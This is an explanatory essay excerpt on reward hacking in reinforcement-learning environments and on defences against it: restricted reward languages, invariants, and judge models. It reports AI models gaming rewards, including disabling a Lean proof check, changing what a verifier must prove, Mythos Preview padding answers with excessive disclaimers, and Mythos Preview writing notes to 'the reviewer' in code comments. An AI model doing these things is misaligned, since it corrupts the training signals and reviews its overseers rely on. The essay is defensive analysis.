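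Repairs also need testing. Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests an AI model wrote to block attacks also rejected the correct solution. An AI judge declared seven of eight vulnerable tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Even after engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, Rajan found flaws in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

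### A restricted language for rewards

A developer could write rewards in a language that can't read files and can loop only over lists of fixed length. The original function would not compile, but the revised one would. It takes ten true/false values, so its input can't include a second copy of the same test. Those values have only 1,024 possible combinations, so a tool could check every one.

Like Clarity, such a language can't check whether its inputs are true. If the test runner reports ten passes for a broken library, the function will correctly calculate a reward of at least 100. The closest practice at an AI company may be Anthropic's rule that rewards and tasks must follow an agreed specification. But Anthropic changed several things at once and doesn't report the effect of this rule alone.

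Even a reward based on mathematical proofs can fail this way. In a task from Terminal-Bench 4.1, Rajan's attacker got Lean to accept a bad proof by switching off one of its final checks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs that a verifier could prove correct. It warns that the reward may rise partly because the model changes what the verifier has to prove.

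### Rewards that come from models and rubrics

All this assumes that the reward is a short program. Many rewards now come from a model trained on human preferences, or from a language model that scores answers against a written rubric. For these, a proof about the code establishes little. It could show that points for honesty stay between 0 and 10, but not that the most honest answers get the most points. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes the general problem of models that learn to produce whatever their scorer rates highly.

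A model used as a judge may give different verdicts on the same input. *Veritas* found that the judge in one benchmark, MCP-Atlas, did so in 72 of 500 tasks. The judge also rejected a correct answer in 47 tasks when only the wording had changed.

The objection is strong against invariants and restricted languages, because the part that matters is the judgement itself, but it is weaker against the other practices. For example, Mythos Preview wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, and a developer could remove comments before the judge reads the code. Hired attackers can look for answers that fool a judge as well as for bugs in a program. Rajan also recommends running the code wherever that can settle the question and using a judge only for the rest.

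Potential-based shaping also works when the potential is a judge model's rating of the agent's progress. The bonuses cancel even if the rating is poor, as long as the developer saves each rating and subtracts that same number at the next step. If the judge instead rates the same state twice, and gives the library 5 when the agent arrives and 3 when it leaves, the agent gains 2 points from the inconsistency and can go around the loop again.
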